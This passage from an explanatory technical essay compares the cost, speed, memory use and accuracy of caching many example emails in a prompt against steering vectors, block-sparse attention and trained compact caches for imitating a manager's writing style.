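With prompt caching, the developer keeps the key-value cache between requests and charges less when the next request starts with the same text. The charge for writing to the cache replaces the ordinary input charge rather than adding to it, so the emails cost $0.51 on the first request. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prompts with many examples among the main uses. The cache lasts five minutes by default, and each use resets that time at no extra charge.

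OpenAI's *Flagship models* describes a similar scheme with longer cache lifetimes of 30 minutes and 12 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, or $10 or $20 to write them to the cache and $0.40 to read them from it. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much in each case.

The cost of 1,000 requests depends on their timing. The last column below is based on 40 evenly spaced requests per eight-hour day for 25 days. The requests are 12 minutes apart, so the manager needs Anthropic's one-hour cache or OpenAI's 30-minute cache, and she pays for one cache write each morning.

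| Model | No caching | One write, then 999 reads | 40 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $409.60 | $20.97 | $40.45 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $819.20 | $41.94 | $65.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $204.80 | $10.49 | $16.38 |

These figures cover only the example emails. A 300-token draft from Opus 5.5 adds $0.006, so the emails cost more than three times as much as the draft even when they are read from the cache.

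Caching can also raise the bill. If she uses GPT-6.2 Astra for six drafts a day, two hours apart, the emails cost $4.92 a day without caching. The 30-minute cache expires between drafts, so she pays for a new write on every request and the total rises to $6.14. With the 12-hour cache, the total is $2.25. OpenAI turns caching on by default with the 30-minute lifetime, so someone who rarely sends requests should change the setting.

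The start of the prompt must also match exactly from one request to the next, so the emails should come first, in a fixed order, with the new subject line after them. She has to mark where the reusable part ends. The subject line changes every time, so if she puts the mark after it, she can pay for a write on every request and never get a cheap read.

The caching discount favors randomly chosen examples over retrieved ones. A random set can stay the same for every request, but a retrieval system picks new examples each time, and these cost the full rate. On Opus 5.5, 256 cached emails cost about as much as 13 freshly retrieved ones.

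The price per token can also jump at a length threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 charges $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and $0.50 per million for all the tokens in a longer prompt. The 256 emails cost 5.1 cents uncached, but 249 emails cost 1.0 cent and leave 400 tokens below the threshold for the rest of the request. Leaving out seven emails would cut the cost of her examples by about 80%.

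If the company that drafts a million emails a day used the same exemplars for every email, cached reads on Opus 5.5 would cost about $20,500 a day. At that volume, replacing the exemplars with a vector could be worth a lot of work. The manager, with her 40 drafts a day, would save about $40 a month by making the same change.

### The one-off cost of a vector

Building a difference-of-means vector requires running the model on the 256 target emails and 256 contrasting ones, a total of 204,800 tokens. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B took 13 seconds to process 90,000 tokens as a single context on one A100 graphics processor (GPU). Attention takes less computation per token when texts are short and processed separately, so all 512 emails should take half a minute at most.

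Writing the contrasting emails costs more than reading them. If a model generates all 256 at full length, it writes 102,400 tokens, a one-time cost to the manager of about $2 on Opus 5.5 or $1 on GPT-6.2 Sol.

Tuning is the larger expense, and comparisons often leave it out. Suppose she tries every second layer of the 32-layer model at eight strengths each, with 50 test drafts per setting:

16 layers × 8 strengths × 50 drafts = 6,400 drafts

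At 300 tokens per draft, the model writes 1.92 million tokens, more than nine times as many as it read to build the vector. The drafts also need scoring. If Opus 5.5 judges each one against five of her real emails, it reads about 2,500 tokens per draft, and the input alone costs $64, enough to pay for about 3,100 cached readings of the whole folder.

A coarser search is much cheaper. She could test 16 layers at one strength and then eight strengths at the best layer, which takes 1,200 drafts and $12 of judging. But the best layer at one strength may not be the best at another. If she changed models, she would only have to paste the prompt into the new one, but she would have to repeat the work on the vector, because a vector built from one model's activations doesn't fit another's.

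The dollar comparison is rough because the two methods would run on different models. A steering vector requires access to the model's activations, so the manager would need to run an open model on hardware she owns or rents. For a small office, running that hardware could easily cost more than the $40 a month she would pay for cached emails.

### What caching does not remove

Caching the prompt avoids reprocessing the emails on each request, but every token of the draft still attends to all of them. For a 300-token draft, each attention head makes about 31 million comparisons between queries and email keys. Bertsch and colleagues give this as a reason fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when speed matters most.

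In 2,300 runs, OpenAI found that caching reduced the time to the first token of the answer by 7% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 67% for prompts above 150,000 tokens. For a prompt as long as the manager's folder, the saving should be closer to 67%. Caching shortens only the wait before the answer starts and doesn't speed up decoding.

Decoding speed usually depends on how fast the GPU can read from memory. For each new token, the GPU reads Llama-3.1-8B's 16 GB of weights and, with the folder in the prompt, another 13.4 GB of keys and values. By that estimate, each token takes about 1.8 times as long with the folder as without it.

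Xiao and colleagues measured a smaller difference on classification. With 90,000 tokens of cached exemplars, Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.8 questions per second, compared with 8.9 for a fine-tuned version that read only the question. A steered model's prompt would be equally short, so its speed should be close to the fine-tuned model's. The gap would probably be wider for a whole email, since a label is only a few tokens long. In the one direct measurement on personal writing, a style vector was faster than two retrieved texts on some tasks and slower on others.

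The difference becomes much larger when one GPU serves many people. A server normally generates many answers at once, because it can load the weights once and use them for every answer. But each person's folder needs its own cache, and on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, the weights leave room for the caches of only four folders of this size. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 GPU. The maximum number of tokens generated per second, across all users, fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. If everyone used the same folder, the server could keep one copy of the cache and the loss would be smaller.

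The exemplars also take up space in the context window. They fill 11% of GPT-6 Astra's input limit, which hardly matters, but 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,000-token window. A long email thread, its attachments and the draft would have to fit into the remaining 25,600 tokens, whereas a vector would leave the whole window free for them.

### Whether long prompts make the model worse

Long contexts can make answers worse as well as slower. Bertsch and colleagues review earlier research which found that some models failed to use material in the middle of a long context or worked well only with inputs much shorter than their stated limit.

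Position seems to matter less when the context consists of exemplars. Xiao and colleagues selected blocks of exemplars for each question and varied their order. Llama 2 averaged 86.2% over five classification datasets with the blocks in their original order, 86.5% with the most relevant blocks last, and 85.7% with the original order reversed. If the model had been failing to use part of the prompt, moving the relevant exemplars should have had a larger effect.

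A translation test by Eyuboglu and colleagues gives more reason for caution. A model translated from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook in its context. It scored about 11 points lower with the first 130,000 tokens of the book than with a 60,000-token selection from it, as measured by chrF, a 100-point scale based on overlap in short runs of characters. Irrelevant text may have lowered the score, but the longer version also stopped before the end of the book, so missing material could explain part of the difference.

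The classification and reasoning studies found that adding examples helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Chung and colleagues' geometry prompts are the closest in length to the manager's. If a worked solution takes about 800 tokens, 128 of them take about 100,000, and prompts of that size still helped Qwen3-14B.

None of these experiments tested whether filling a prompt with examples makes a model handle the rest of the request less accurately. The manager might get a draft that sounds exactly like her but gives the wrong delivery date. She could check by asking for drafts that must include facts from a client's message, then counting the errors with 10, 64 and 256 emails in the prompt. Counting the errors in steered drafts too would show which method causes more.

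### Reading only some of the exemplars

Between the full prompt and a single vector, there are methods that keep the exemplars' keys and values but use fewer of them. Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, needs no training:

1. The model reads the exemplars in blocks of 50, each attending to only a few others, as in the block-attention experiment.
2. The software stores the keys and values of every block.
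3. For each new question, a search program picks the most relevant blocks, up to 30% of the total, and the model attends only to those.

With Llama-3.1-8B and 90,000 tokens of exemplars, the results were:

| Method | Preparation | Questions per second | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exemplars for each question, no cache | 2 seconds | 0.4 | 91% |
| All exemplars, cached | 13 seconds | 6.8 | 91% |
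| Block-sparse attention | 7 seconds | 7.7 | 90% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Over 40 minutes | 8.9 | 83% |

Block-sparse attention was 13% faster than the ordinary cached prompt and lost about one point of accuracy. The paper also reports that it more than doubled the speed of Llama 2 with 30,000 tokens, from 1.5 to 3.4 questions per second. Llama 2 has 32 key-value heads per layer instead of 8, so its cache is four times as large and skipping most of it saves much more time. Newer designs have already removed much of the problem this method addresses.

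The method reduces the computation needed to add exemplars, because the model has to process only the new block. It doesn't reduce storage, since any block may be relevant to the next question. It also suits the manager poorly, because her 256 emails make only about five blocks and a 30% selection would keep one or two. Xiao and colleagues warn that the method won't help with tasks that require combining information from all the exemplars, and imitating a person's style may be such a task.

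The first step alone is unoptimized because the model uses the same random exemplars every time, but the full method is optimized, since the software selects exemplars for each question. In a test with Llama 2 and 30,000 tokens, the first step alone lowered average accuracy from 84% to 82%.

### Training a smaller cache

Eyuboglu and colleagues go further and train a small cache to stand in for a large one. They call the trained cache a Cartridge. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and works as follows:

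1. The model reads a piece of the text, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and writes a conversation about it. Five general types of instruction, such as asking for a summary or a question, keep the conversations varied.
2. The software creates a cache with room for a few hundred or a few thousand tokens and fills it with the keys and values of the text's opening tokens.
3. Training adjusts those keys and values so that the model, with only the small cache, predicts the conversations as it did with the real text in its context.

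The third step minimizes

sum of D(p(next token | piece of text, conversation so far) ‖ p(next token | small cache, conversation so far))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match.

On average across the benchmarks, the trained caches matched the full context with 38.6 times less memory and let a server generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving ranged from about 10 times on questions about medical records to 100 times on questions about research papers. Shortening the text, summarizing it or discarding part of its cache lowered quality quickly once it cut memory by more than half.

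The conversations were essential. A small cache trained to predict the text itself reproduced it almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of question. The starting values also mattered. On the medical records, accuracy was 29.9% when training started from random numbers and 55.3% when it started from the opening tokens.

A trained cache also harmed the model's other abilities less than LoRA did. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge unrelated to the text, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 as the LoRA adapter got larger. With trained caches of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3.

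At the average saving, the manager's 13.4 GB would shrink to about 0.35 GB. But even though the method is thoroughly optimized, training takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or four GPU-hours. I2CL requires much lighter training.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Cartridges on documents, not on examples of a behavior. They train the cache on conversations about what a text contains, so a Cartridge made from the manager's folder might answer questions about old invoices without writing like her. She would probably need to replace those conversations with new emails that the model wrote in her style.

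The pieces would also have to be longer. A piece of 4,096 tokens holds about ten emails, so the trained cache would learn to copy the model's behavior with ten exemplars. To capture the effect of all 256, the model would have to keep the whole folder in its context while it wrote the training examples. Training would then take more compute, though the model would need to read the folder only once.

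For an office where 500 people each want drafts in their own style, full caches would take 6.7 TB, trained caches would take about 174 GB and 2,000 GPU-hours of training, and vectors would take 4 MB plus a search for each person's settings. Xiao and colleagues point out that a server can instead delete a full cache and recompute it when someone needs it, which would take around 15 seconds on an A100 for a folder of this size.
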